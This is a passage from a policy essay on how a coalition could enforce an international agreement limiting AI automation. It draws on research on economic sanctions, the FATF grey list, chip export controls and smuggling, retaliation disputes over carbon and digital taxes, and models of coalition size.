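Some of these percentages come from very few cases. Only 33 outcomes, for example, fall under "other major policy change".

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition of the same research had listed among 115 cases, and accepted only five. Pape credits sanctions only if the target made a significant concession after the sender threatened or imposed them, and if nothing else explains the concession better. In 18 of the 40 cases, Pape found that force had decided the outcome. For instance, the earlier edition counted India's 1948 blockade of Hyderabad as a success, although the Indian army had conquered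 the territory in four days. In eight other cases the target made no real concession, six were not cases of sanctions, and three were unclear.

Pape also leaves out trade disputes, in which a government asks only which choice will make it richer. The target of political sanctions already knows that it would be richer if it gave in. Baldwin, a political scientist, suspects that the two sides of this debate are talking about different things. An AI agreement would fall between Pape's categories. A non-party that automates to get rich would compare its gains with the value of the coalition's market, as in a trade dispute, but the coalition would also ask it to rewrite its domestic law.

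Both counts may miss cases where the threat of sanctions was enough. A government that would rather give in than suffer sanctions has good reason to do so as soon as it believes the threat. Suppose a coalition threatens 100 governments and 50 give in. It then imposes sanctions on the other 50, and 10 of those give in. A study of imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 20%, although the coalition got its way in 60 of the 100 cases. Researchers call this a selection effect, because the governments under sanctions are mostly the stubborn ones.

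Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, compared threatened and imposed US sanctions in 195 disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection. US procedures for such disputes make threats explicit, so researchers can identify the ones that were never carried out. Targets made significant concessions in 67% of the 135 disputes where the United States only threatened sanctions, and in 42% of the 60 where it imposed them. The gap was widest for labour standards, where 15 of 26 threats succeeded but none of the seven imposed sanctions did.

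These results are encouraging for a coalition that wants to regulate how other countries produce things. But the demands were narrow, and they came from one of the world's largest markets. The coalition would also have to impose sanctions sometimes, or governments would stop believing its threats.

The Global Sanctions Database is much larger, with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, report that 455 of them aimed to defend human rights. About 40% of those ended in full or partial success, 5% in a settlement and 15% in failure, and the other 40% were still in force. The database relies on official statements, and a government that wants to lift its sanctions has a reason to announce that they worked. Among sanctions with aims unrelated to security, those meant to change a specific policy failed most often, and an AI coalition would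 be demanding that kind of change.

Researchers also disagree about which sanctions work best. CNAS (2019), an American security think tank, puts the success rate at about 40% for conventional sanctions and 20% for most targeted ones, but Felbermayr's team reports that targeted sanctions usually do better than broad ones. *A meta analysis of determinants of success and failure of economic sanctions* (2025) reviewed 37 studies and found no consensus on the size or even the direction of the main factors' effects, after almost four decades of research. The pattern in the table is therefore only a rough guide.

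### Treaties with penalties

A treaty can set out its penalties in advance. The 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which the International AI Organization plan cites, drew on 224 studies of treaties' effects. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. In those five fields, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

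Because states choose which treaties get penalties, the review cannot show that adding enforcement to a weak treaty would improve it. To compare results from different fields, the researchers converted them to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. A small effect measured with a lot of data can therefore score higher than a large effect measured with little. An average can also hide exceptions, and the Montreal Protocol is probably one.

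The bigger limitation for an AI agreement is that expulsion threatens only states that have already joined. Even if it restricted trade, an AI agreement would also differ from a trade treaty, because its members would be giving up something profitable rather than exchanging access to each other's markets.

### The money-laundering lists

Targets are more likely to comply with financial sanctions than with trade sanctions, according to research that Felbermayr and colleagues summarise. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts financial pressure on countries without imposing sanctions itself. The G7 set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. Like the proposed AI organisation, it judges whole states.

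Experts from other countries first compare a state's laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations and assess how well it enforces them. A state that does badly normally has about a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF puts it on the "grey list" and agrees an action plan with its government. The FATF reviews the list three times a year and removes a state once it has completed the plan and a visiting team has confirmed the changes.

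The FATF's "blacklist" is for the most serious cases, such as Iran and North Korea. The FATF asks governments to make their banks check transactions with these countries more strictly and, for the worst offenders, to take countermeasures such as barring those countries' banks from opening branches.

Being on the grey list can be expensive even though it carries no formal penalty, because foreign banks and investors become more cautious. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. An earlier study of payment records by Matthew Collin and colleagues found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments but sent as many as before. The effect varies a lot. The United Arab Emirates attracted record foreign investment while it was on the list from 2022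 to 2024, but it is a rich financial centre and investors had other reasons to go there.

The lists do lead countries to pass laws. Pakistan, which was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, completed 34 actions to get off it, and its courts convicted leaders of militant groups of financing terrorism. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. It also found that many still struggled to prosecute complex cases or to find out who owned shell companies. Nobody can reliably measure how much money criminals launder, so it is unclear how far the new laws have reduced it.

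An AI coalition could expect a similar result. A grey-listed government might quickly pass a law on human control without changing much in its factories. If it did enforce the law, it would give up far more than most FATF members do, since a law against money laundering rarely slows a country's growth much.

The FATF's lists have worked less well against powerful states. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, but in the following years it did not agree to Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia.

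### Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They also cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main messaging system for international payments, and stopped buying most Russian oil. Russia's economy shrank by a little over 1% that year, then grew by about 4% in each of the next two years, helped by heavy military spending. Russia had still not withdrawn after more than three years of sanctions.

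According to Felbermayr and colleagues, almost all scholars had expected the sanctions to do serious economic damage without getting Russia out of Ukraine. Most supported the sanctions anyway, partly because making an invasion costly might deter the next one.

Russia reduced the damage by diverting its trade. China and India bought 26% of its crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75% in early 2023, at a discount. Russia's cost of trading with China, India and Turkey also fell by more than ordinary diversion would explain. One estimate cited by Felbermayr and colleagues suggests Russia may even have gained more from this trade than it lost in trade with the sanctioning countries. The estimate leaves out losses outside trade, such as the frozen reserves, but it still shows how much a large country can recover if other large countries keep buying from it. If a coalition closed its markets to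 AI-made goods, the producers would probably offer them more cheaply elsewhere.

Secondary sanctions are meant to stop the target from trading through third countries. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion for processing transactions for countries under American sanctions, rather than lose access to the American financial system. On average, secondary sanctions reduce third countries' trade with the target. Felbermayr and colleagues report that Cuba was hurt more by the effect of American sanctions on its trade with other countries than by the loss of direct trade with the United States.

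In December 2023 the United States threatened to penalise foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Some Chinese and Turkish banks then delayed or refused Russian payments, and Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024. Traders turned to smaller banks that did little business in dollars, so the threat raised costs without ending the trade.

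The United States has also tried tariffs for the same purpose. In March 2025 it announced a 25% tariff on countries that bought Venezuelan oil, according to Chatham House. In August 2025 it added a 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. A coalition could impose tariffs on countries that resold a non-party's AI services, but it would start a dispute with governments that had never promised to limit AI.

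### Chips for China

The American controls on chip exports to China are the nearest precedent for denying chips to countries under the International AI Organization plan. They began in October 2022 with limits on the best AI chips and on machines for making advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of those machines, later adopted their own controls.

In EconoFact's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024), Drezner points out that the chip controls on China make no real demand, so China can do nothing to have them lifted. In slides for an MIT seminar, he calls this approach strategic denial and says it needs other countries' cooperation, which is helpful but not essential when the aim is to extract a concession through financial pressure. Success rates for sanctions therefore don't apply to the chip controls, and the main question is how much they have slowed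 China down.

American chip export controls have made computing power scarcer in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem than money. But later that year DeepSeek released a strong model trained on about 2,000 slower chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the first American limits. Airbnb and DoorDash now run open models made by Chinese developers. Nobody can say how many months the controls have delayed these developers, because we can't observe how they would have progressed without them.

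The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic chipmakers. In 2023 the phone company Huawei surprised American officials with an advanced chip that the manufacturer SMIC had made on older machines. In September 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying one of the chips that Nvidia still sold in China. By December President Trump was willing to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. But by then China's government valued relief from the controls less, because it wanted those customers to buy from its own chip industry.

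Other chips reached China illegally. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. This was the first time he had acknowledged it, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

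Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025. Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's data centres, but Huang told senators that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he describes new software that helps locate Nvidia's chips, but says that no company can stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that view, though it is hard to dispute. A coalition's customs officers would also struggle to tell what was in a customer's boxes if the seller of the chips could not.

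Chinese developers can also use the chips without importing them. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that they were working remotely on advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators of both parties want tighter controls. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

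### Asking a state to give up automation

Pressure has worked best when the demand was modest, and limiting AI across a whole economy would be a large demand. It would probably count as a major policy change in the categories used by Hufbauer and colleagues, who found that sanctions achieved such changes 30% of the time. A coalition could ask for less at first, such as human approval of loans and dismissals. That would resemble the demands in the disputes Drezner studied over labour and environmental rules, where threats often succeeded.

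States friendly to the country imposing sanctions gave in more often than hostile ones, and none of the attempts to win a major policy change from a hostile state succeeded. Friendly states have more to lose from a quarrel and less reason to fear that a concession will weaken them in the next one. If the United States led the coalition, Canada or Japan would probably respond to pressure more readily than China. China might reasonably fear that having less automation would weaken its economy and army in a later conflict.

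Sanctions seem to work only slightly better when the target depends more on the sender's market. The sender accounted for an average of 33% of the target's trade in successful cases and 29% in failures, though the gap was wider for the most ambitious demands. Economic damage predicted success more reliably, but the damage has usually been small. Sanctions cost the target more than 5% of its national income in only six of the 40 successes that Pape re-examined.

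AI automation could be worth more to a country than sanctions cost it. Suppose automation raises a non-party's income by 2% in the first year, 4% in the second and 6% in the third, while sanctions cost it a steady 5%. By the third year, the country gains more from AI than it loses to sanctions. In practice, the cost of sanctions would probably fall as the country found other customers, while AI kept improving.

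The target also needs to know what will end the pressure. The FATF's action plans show a government which laws to pass and when the next review will take place. A coalition could offer a similar plan and restore access to its market in stages. The threat would be more likely to work if it came before the country automated, while workers still had their jobs and the government would be giving up only expected gains.

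## How do targeted states retaliate?

A targeted state can tax the coalition's exports, cancel orders with its companies or withhold something they need. It can also threaten to do these things before the coalition's measure takes effect. Since 2011, powerful governments have used such threats against countries that tried to charge foreign companies for carbon emissions or to tax American technology firms. Only some of those charges survived.

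### Airlines in the EU's carbon market

From January 2012 the EU required airlines of every nationality to hold carbon allowances for the whole of each flight to or from its airports, including the part outside Europe. Airlines got most of their allowances free, so the rule cost only one or two euros per passenger on an overseas flight (Vihma and van Asselt 2014, *The Conflict over Aviation Emissions*).

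Several American airlines challenged the law at the EU's Court of Justice and lost in December 2011. The court's adviser, Juliane Kokott, had argued that the law did not regulate how airlines flew outside Europe and only used the length of the flight to calculate what they owed. Under the law, the EU would withdraw the charge if governments agreed on a global scheme through ICAO, the UN aviation agency, and it could exempt countries with their own plans to cut aviation emissions.

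In February 2012, after the ruling, 23 governments, including the United States, China and India, signed a declaration in Moscow listing possible countermeasures, such as charges on European airlines and a ban on taking part in the scheme (Oliphant 2012, *Trade War Over EU Airport Fees Averted*). Russia considered limiting European flights over Siberia. China and India told their airlines not to comply without permission, and the US Congress prepared a law that would let the government forbid American airlines to comply. China also held up purchases from Airbus, the European aircraft maker. According to Skift, Airbus valued the blocked deals at $12 billion or more and postponed part of a production increase that would have created 1,000 jobs.

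That autumn, VoxEU's *Should EU suspend its airline emissions charge?* argued that the EU should ignore the threats. The Airbus orders were worth several billion euros, while the EU had bought €292 billion of goods from China in 2011, so China had far more to lose from a trade war. The column also predicted that the EU's slow lawmaking would make a retreat difficult.

On 12 November 2012 the European Commission announced that it would "stop the clock" for a year on its emissions charge for flights to and from other continents. The charge now applied only to flights within Europe, which cut the emissions it covered from 210 million tonnes to 84 million. Two weeks later, China Eastern Airlines announced an order for 60 Airbus planes.

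Officially, the EU wanted to encourage the ICAO talks, but Vihma and van Asselt think the pressure mattered more, because France and Germany were worried about Airbus, and Britain about London's position as a hub for transatlantic flights. T&E's *Is China dictating Europe's climate policy?* reports that the president of Airbus wrote to China's aviation chief four days after the announcement and took some of the credit. Airbus had reason to exaggerate its influence to a large customer, but the timing and the governments' own statements also support the view that the pressure worked. VoxEU had compared China's total losses with Europe's, but the totals mattered less than the fact that Europe's losses would fall on one company with factories in Germany, France, Spain and Britain.

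The scheme itself had worked, with most airlines worldwide complying in 2012. But after a year the EU's member states kept the narrower version, and even rejected a Commission proposal to charge only for the part of each flight inside European airspace.

The dispute still affects EU policy. In July 2026 the Commission proposed a carbon charge on flights to any airport within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt from 2029, which would include Istanbul and Dubai (Lecca 2026, *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East*). Knauth (2026), in *EU will Emissionshandel für Flüge auch außerhalb Europas*, notes that this radius excludes the United States, India and China, which all fought the original charge, but covers the Gulf and Turkish airlines that have won passengers from European ones. ICAO objected despite these exclusions.

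### The shipping levy

The United States went further in opposing a carbon price for ships, threatening countries merely for supporting the agreement. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved the draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. Ships would pay for emissions above a limit that tightened over time, and the money would help developing countries switch to cleaner shipping. The members planned to formally adopt the framework in October.

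The United States had walked out of the April meeting and warned of "reciprocal measures". In August, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and three other cabinet members put governments "on notice" that the United States would retaliate if the IMO adopted the framework, according to E&E News' *Rubio threatens to retaliate against countries that support shipping carbon tax*. On the eve of the October meeting, the administration listed measures it might take against the framework's sponsors, including port fees, limits on port access, visa restrictions and sanctions, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*. A letter published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott urged the administration to use its trade talks with many of the framework's supporters as leverage.

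On 17 October, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year and won by 57 votes to 49. The delay needed only a simple majority, while adoption would have needed two-thirds. The motion would have failed if four governments had switched sides. Some governments that voted for the delay had backed the framework in April, and Japan abstained (Argus, *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing*, 2025). Greece and Cyprus, which both have large shipping industries, also abstained, breaking with the agreed EU position (Politis, *EU Rift at IMO as Cyprus and Greece Abstain*).

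The vote to delay the IMO's shipping emissions rules does not show how many governments gave in to threats. China also supported the delay, Lloyd's List reported, and probably not out of fear of the United States. Some delegates blamed outside pressure, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. Under IMO rules, states with more than half of the world's shipping tonnage can overturn an adopted measure. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's tonnage, which made these small states worth threatening.

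A year later, in September 2026, the framework was still largely intact (Schuler 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). But the IMO did not hold the postponed vote when it met again in the first week of December. Its secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to implement (Gao 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Instead, members agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Ships would have to comply from 2030 at the earliest.

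The outline is weaker. It drops the two-tier system of emissions targets for now and leaves the new targets undecided. It also lets shipping companies that miss their targets invest in clean-shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, an idea from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. These companies could earn a return on those investments, as Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out. The United States still opposes any mandatory carbon price and proposes a voluntary reward scheme that would include liquefied natural gas, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

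A leading AI state could use the same method against an AI agreement, without waiting for the coalition to restrict its exports. While likely members were deciding whether to sign, it could threaten each one separately with a penalty larger than that country's benefit from joining.

### Digital taxes and technology fines

Digital services taxes apply to the revenue that large online companies earn from users in a country. Most of these companies are American, and the US government has usually responded with Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it investigate foreign trade practices and impose tariffs over them.

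France introduced a 3% digital services tax in 2019. The United States investigated and threatened tariffs of up to 100% on $2.4 billion of French goods, including champagne and handbags. France paused collection for most of 2020, then resumed it. In 2021 the United States dropped its threats against France and four other European countries, which agreed to remove their taxes once a global deal on taxing large companies took effect. That deal stalled, and the countries kept their taxes. Britain kept its 2% tax when it signed a trade deal with the United States in May 2025.

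Canada, which sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, gave way over its 3% digital tax. President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due. Two days later Canada halted collection and promised to repeal the tax. The talks resumed, but at the beginning of August the United States still raised its tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%. India abolished the last of its digital taxes in April 2025, but by the end of August most of its exports to the United States faced tariffs of 50%, 25 points of which were imposed because India bought Russian oil. Other governments have less reason to concede after seeing that concessions did not protect either country for long.

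American pressure has also spread from taxes to regulation. In August 2025 Trump threatened any country with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory with higher tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports. On 24 July 2026 he announced an investigation into the EU's trade practices over its fines on American technology companies (CBS News 2026, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). Three weeks later the United States threatened action over EU laws that require large companies to address environmental harm and human rights abuses in their supply chains. It acknowledged "some positive reforms" but wanted more (Wälde 2026, *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules*). The EU had already narrowed those laws, partly because European companies had also asked it to.

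An AI coalition that required human control over automated services would regulate many of the same companies that existing digital rules cover. If the United States stayed outside the agreement, it would probably treat the requirement as another discriminatory digital rule.

### The carbon border charge

The EU has so far kept its carbon border charge despite opposition from three of its largest trading partners. The United States considers the charge discriminatory (Euronews' *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers*, 2026), and in October 2026 the US Trade Representative began examining whether the charge and its planned expansion harm American producers (Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*). India has long objected that the charge shifts the cost of climate policy onto poorer countries. Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade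 war with India* (2026) described growing opposition around the world before the COP31 climate summit in November, which ended without an agreement.

China's commerce ministry opened a public consultation on the EU's carbon border charge on 1 December, after complaints from Chinese exporters. The ministry is asking whether the charge breaks trade agreements or discriminates against Chinese companies (Xinhua's *China seeks public opinion on EU carbon border mechanism's impact on trade* (2026)). On the same day, EU negotiators agreed to extend the charge. The consultation could be a step toward retaliation, although it doesn't commit China to act.

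The EU has made some concessions. In an August 2025 joint statement with the United States, it pointed to the new exemption for small importers and promised to work on "additional flexibilities". In the trade deal it concluded with India in January 2026, it agreed to give India any flexibility it gave another country. This promise makes it harder for the EU to give in to the United States, because it would have to offer the same terms to India, which sells it far more of the steel the charge covers.

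On 25 November 2026, the United States proposed Section 301 tariffs on some goods from China, the EU, India and others, officially because these economies produce more than they should and undercut American companies. The rate for some Chinese goods would be 20%, and could rise to 40% if China broke its trade truce with the United States (Jones 2026, *US proposes Section 301 tariffs on China, EU and dozens of countries*). The tariffs could still become a bargaining chip. The administration hopes to complete the procedure by January, shortly before importers can start buying carbon certificates on 1 February. In a separate announcement on 25 November, it openly described higher tariffs on Brazilian sugar and aircraft as a way to bring Brazil to the negotiating table.

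American tariff threats are weaker because courts can strike the tariffs down. The Supreme Court struck down an earlier set of country-by-country tariffs in February 2026, and Jones reports that judges also seemed ready to rule against the forced-labour duties. A government that can bear the cost of a tariff for a few months may see a court remove it.

### Rare earths

China's controls on rare earths show how much damage a state can do by withholding a small but essential input. Rare earths are a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after the United States announced steep tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets made with them. China was slow to grant the licences, and in May Ford stopped production at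 a Chicago car factory for a week because it had run short of magnets.

That month the United States cut its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%, and China cut its own in return. The magnet shortage was only one reason for the cuts, since tariffs that high were also stopping much of the trade between the two countries.

In October 2025 China announced much wider controls. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export certain products made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for 0.1% or more of the products' value. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later the two governments agreed a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China kept the April licensing requirements.

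A manufacturer that wanted magnets had to tell China in its licence application what it would use them for, and China could refuse anyone whose answer was incomplete. So China did not have to rely on customs officers, who would find it as hard to trace 0.1% of a product's value as to find out who designed a suspension arm. Control over an essential input therefore gives a state much of the information that an importing coalition lacks.

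The controls also cost China little. Its exports of rare earths and magnets earn a few billion dollars a year, while the factories that depend on them produce goods worth many times more.

### Who gave way

The outcomes differed even between countries facing similar threats.

| Measure | Who would bear the retaliation | First payment due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU carbon price for airlines | Mainly Airbus and European airlines | April 2013 | Suspended for intercontinental flights in November 2012 |
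| French digital tax | Exporters of wine, cosmetics and handbags | 2019 | Paused in 2020, then kept |
| Canadian digital tax | Exporters across the economy | 30 June 2025 | Dropped on 29 June 2025 |
| IMO shipping levy | Each government that supported it | Not before adoption | Postponed in 2025 and again in 2026 |
| EU carbon border charge | Not yet clear | By 30 September 2027 | Kept and extended so far |

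Governments gave way before anyone had paid the charges in dispute. France, by contrast, had already collected its tax for 2019 when the threats became serious, so it had revenue to lose by giving in. Deadlines may explain part of this pattern, because a retaliating state has most reason to press its threats just before a charge takes effect. Still, the pattern suggests that the carbon border charge has not yet faced its hardest test.

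Dependence on the other side's market also mattered. Canada could not easily replace its American customers, whereas France faced tariffs on only a small part of its exports and had the support of the rest of the EU. A larger economy offers little protection by itself. The EU's economy was larger than China's during their dispute over airlines, but the EU still retreated. China had retaliated against a company whose home governments had a strong influence on EU policy.

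Domestic supporters probably help a measure survive. European steelmakers want the carbon border charge because it protects them from cheaper imports. The airline charge had no similar support because European airlines also had to pay it. An AI coalition's trade restrictions would probably have domestic supporters, but the coalition's exporters and heavy users of foreign technology would oppose them.

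Five cases are too few to establish any of these explanations firmly. They are also all famous disputes, so they may leave out measures that governments quietly abandoned after a private warning.

### The EU's defence

The EU has since created a legal tool for such disputes, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which took effect in December 2023. It applies when another country uses, or threatens to use, trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The EU adopted it partly because China blocked imports from Lithuania in 2021, after Taiwan opened an office there.

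The European Commission investigates, normally for up to four months. Member states then vote on whether the other country's conduct is coercion, and the Commission tries to negotiate. If negotiation fails, the EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts, or restrictions on intellectual property rights. The EU can therefore retaliate against a country's technology and finance companies even if it buys few of that country's goods.

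The procedure for using the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is slow compared with the threats it is meant to answer. When Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland in January 2026, President Macron of France called for the EU to use the instrument, but Trump withdrew the threat within five days. The possibility of a European response may have contributed to his decision, although stock markets had also fallen and NATO's secretary-general had offered talks.

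The vote is another weak point. A finding of coercion needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Four countries with more than 35% of the population can block it. The four countries that built Airbus planes had about half of the EU's population in 2012, so they could have stopped the EU from using such an instrument if they had preferred to settle with China. A state trying to break up an AI coalition could look for a similar group of members and threaten the industries they share.

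### What a leading AI state could withhold

A country that leads in AI could also stop supplying it to the coalition. Coalition members would still need AI, because an agreement on delegation would let people use it as an assistant. The effect would depend on what the country withheld.

| Withheld | When the parties would feel it | What they could use instead | Cost to the state that withholds it |
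|---|---|---|---|
| Online access to its models | The same day | Open-weight models that they had already downloaded | Its developers lose subscriptions at once |
| Cloud services | Within days | Local providers, after months of moving data and software | Its cloud companies lose large, long-standing customers |
| AI chips | Over several years, as old chips wear out | Older or slower chips from other makers | Its chipmakers lose sales and gain new rivals |

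Cutting off cloud services would probably cause the most immediate disruption, because companies use them to store data and run software that has nothing to do with AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU put Nayara under sanctions. Employees lost access to email and files, and Microsoft restored the service only after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A coalition would have more bargaining power than one refiner, but it could not move millions of companies to other providers in a few days.

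Chips would matter more over time. In August 2025, Trump threatened to withhold them in a dispute over foreign regulation, a motive beyond the military concerns behind American controls on China.

China is also building the legal means to restrict AI exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese developer would need a licence to deploy a restricted model abroad. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse. Exporters must already register the listed technologies in advance while the government completes the list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

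As drafted, these controls would put little pressure on an AI coalition. They do not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, so a foreign company could keep using a Chinese model online. They also exempt technology that is already public, which would include the Qwen models that Airbnb runs. They could matter more for future models if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best ones. China could also tighten the rules quickly once officials had a licensing system in place. Its far wider rare-earth rules of October 2025 came only six months after that year's first licences.

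A coalition that limited delegation to AI would be less exposed to retaliation that cuts off its AI access than countries that had automated fully. Suppose engineers at a party's suspension-arm factory use a non-party's AI as an assistant, and the factory would need 100 employees instead of 80 without it. If the non-party cut off the AI, the wage cost of each arm would rise from $40 to $50 and the price from $100 to $110. The factory would lose some customers but could keep running, whereas a fully automated factory that depended on the same AI would have to stop.

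If the non-party in the bookkeeping example retaliated by stopping its companies from selling AI services to the coalition, it would also be enforcing the ban that the parties had struggled to enforce themselves. Its government would therefore have good reason to retaliate in another area. The United States responded to a shipping levy with threats over visas and port fees, and China responded to tariffs by withholding magnets. Either country could take similar measures against an AI coalition while its own companies kept selling AI there.

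## How large must the coalition be?

A non-party loses more when more markets close to it, and members can bear its retaliation more easily when more of them share it. Most economic research on how many members an agreement needs is about climate change, where a country can likewise gain by staying out while others restrain themselves.

### The tipping point

Barrett (1997) found in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* that a credible threat to restrict trade can bring every country into such an agreement. If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out and trade stays open.

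Suppose, for example, that ten identical countries must decide whether to join an agreement that limits automation. A country that ignores the limit gains 5. A country that observes it gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2, because this reduces the pressure on everyone to replace people. Each country also gains 2 from every country it trades with. Members stop trading with outsiders, but outsiders still trade with each other.

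| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 23 | Stay out |
| 3 | 14 | 23 | Stay out |
| 5 | 22 | 23 | Stay out |
| 6 | 26 | 23 | Join |
| 9 | 38 | 23 | Join |

If six other countries have joined, a country that also joins gets 14 from the restraint of all seven members and 12 from trade with the other six. If it stays out, it gets 5 from automating, 12 from the six members' restraint and 6 from trade with the other three outsiders.

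Without the trade ban, a country would always get 3 more by staying out than by joining. All ten countries would then automate and get 23 each, although they would get 38 each if none of them automated.

With the ban, the two stable outcomes are that nobody joins or everybody does. Once seven countries have joined, none of them wants to leave and the other three want to join. With fewer than seven, members start to leave, which is the cascade that Trager and colleagues warn about.

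A cautious government might stay out even if it preferred the agreement, because staying out always yields 23 and joining could yield as little as 2. A minimum participation clause removes this risk by delaying all obligations until enough countries have ratified. Barrett's result depends on such a clause. The Montreal Protocol's clause required 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. Wagner's estimates suggest that each country that joined the protocol encouraged others to join.

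The members must also be willing to carry out the ban, which costs each of them 2 in lost trade per outsider. They would be willing if they lost more than that by trading with an outsider, for example 3 in business lost to its automated firms. If they lost only 1, they would keep trading, and outsiders could ignore the threat. Barrett (1999) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible mainly because members worried about leakage. Barrett notes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that severe threats are usually harder to believe.

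Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested these ideas in a laboratory, where groups of people played a similar game. In one version, a single player's vote was enough to make trade depend on contributing to the common good. In the other, the link took effect only if a majority large enough to pass the tipping point voted for it. Groups created the link more often in the first version, but cooperation also failed more often. Players were better off overall in the second version. This favours starting an AI agreement with a treaty and a threshold over having one government impose tariffs and hope that others follow.

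The threshold rises as automation becomes more profitable. If the gain from ignoring the limit grew from 5 to 15, the payoff from staying out would be 33, and the agreement would need nine members instead of seven. A coalition that waited several years for enough ratifications might by then need more.

### Climate clubs

Real countries differ in size, trade and the cost of cutting emissions. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) includes these differences in a model of 15 regions. Club members set a minimum price on carbon and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff does not depend on how much carbon went into each product, because its purpose is to make countries join. To decide whether to join, each region compares the cost of cutting its emissions with the climate damage it avoids and the effect on its trade.

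Nordhaus tested four carbon prices, each with tariffs from 0% to 10%.

| Carbon price per tonne | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 of 15 |
| $12.50 or $25 | 2% or more | All 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with no stable group |
| $50 | 6% | 13 of 15 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with no stable group |
| $100 | 10% | Still not all |

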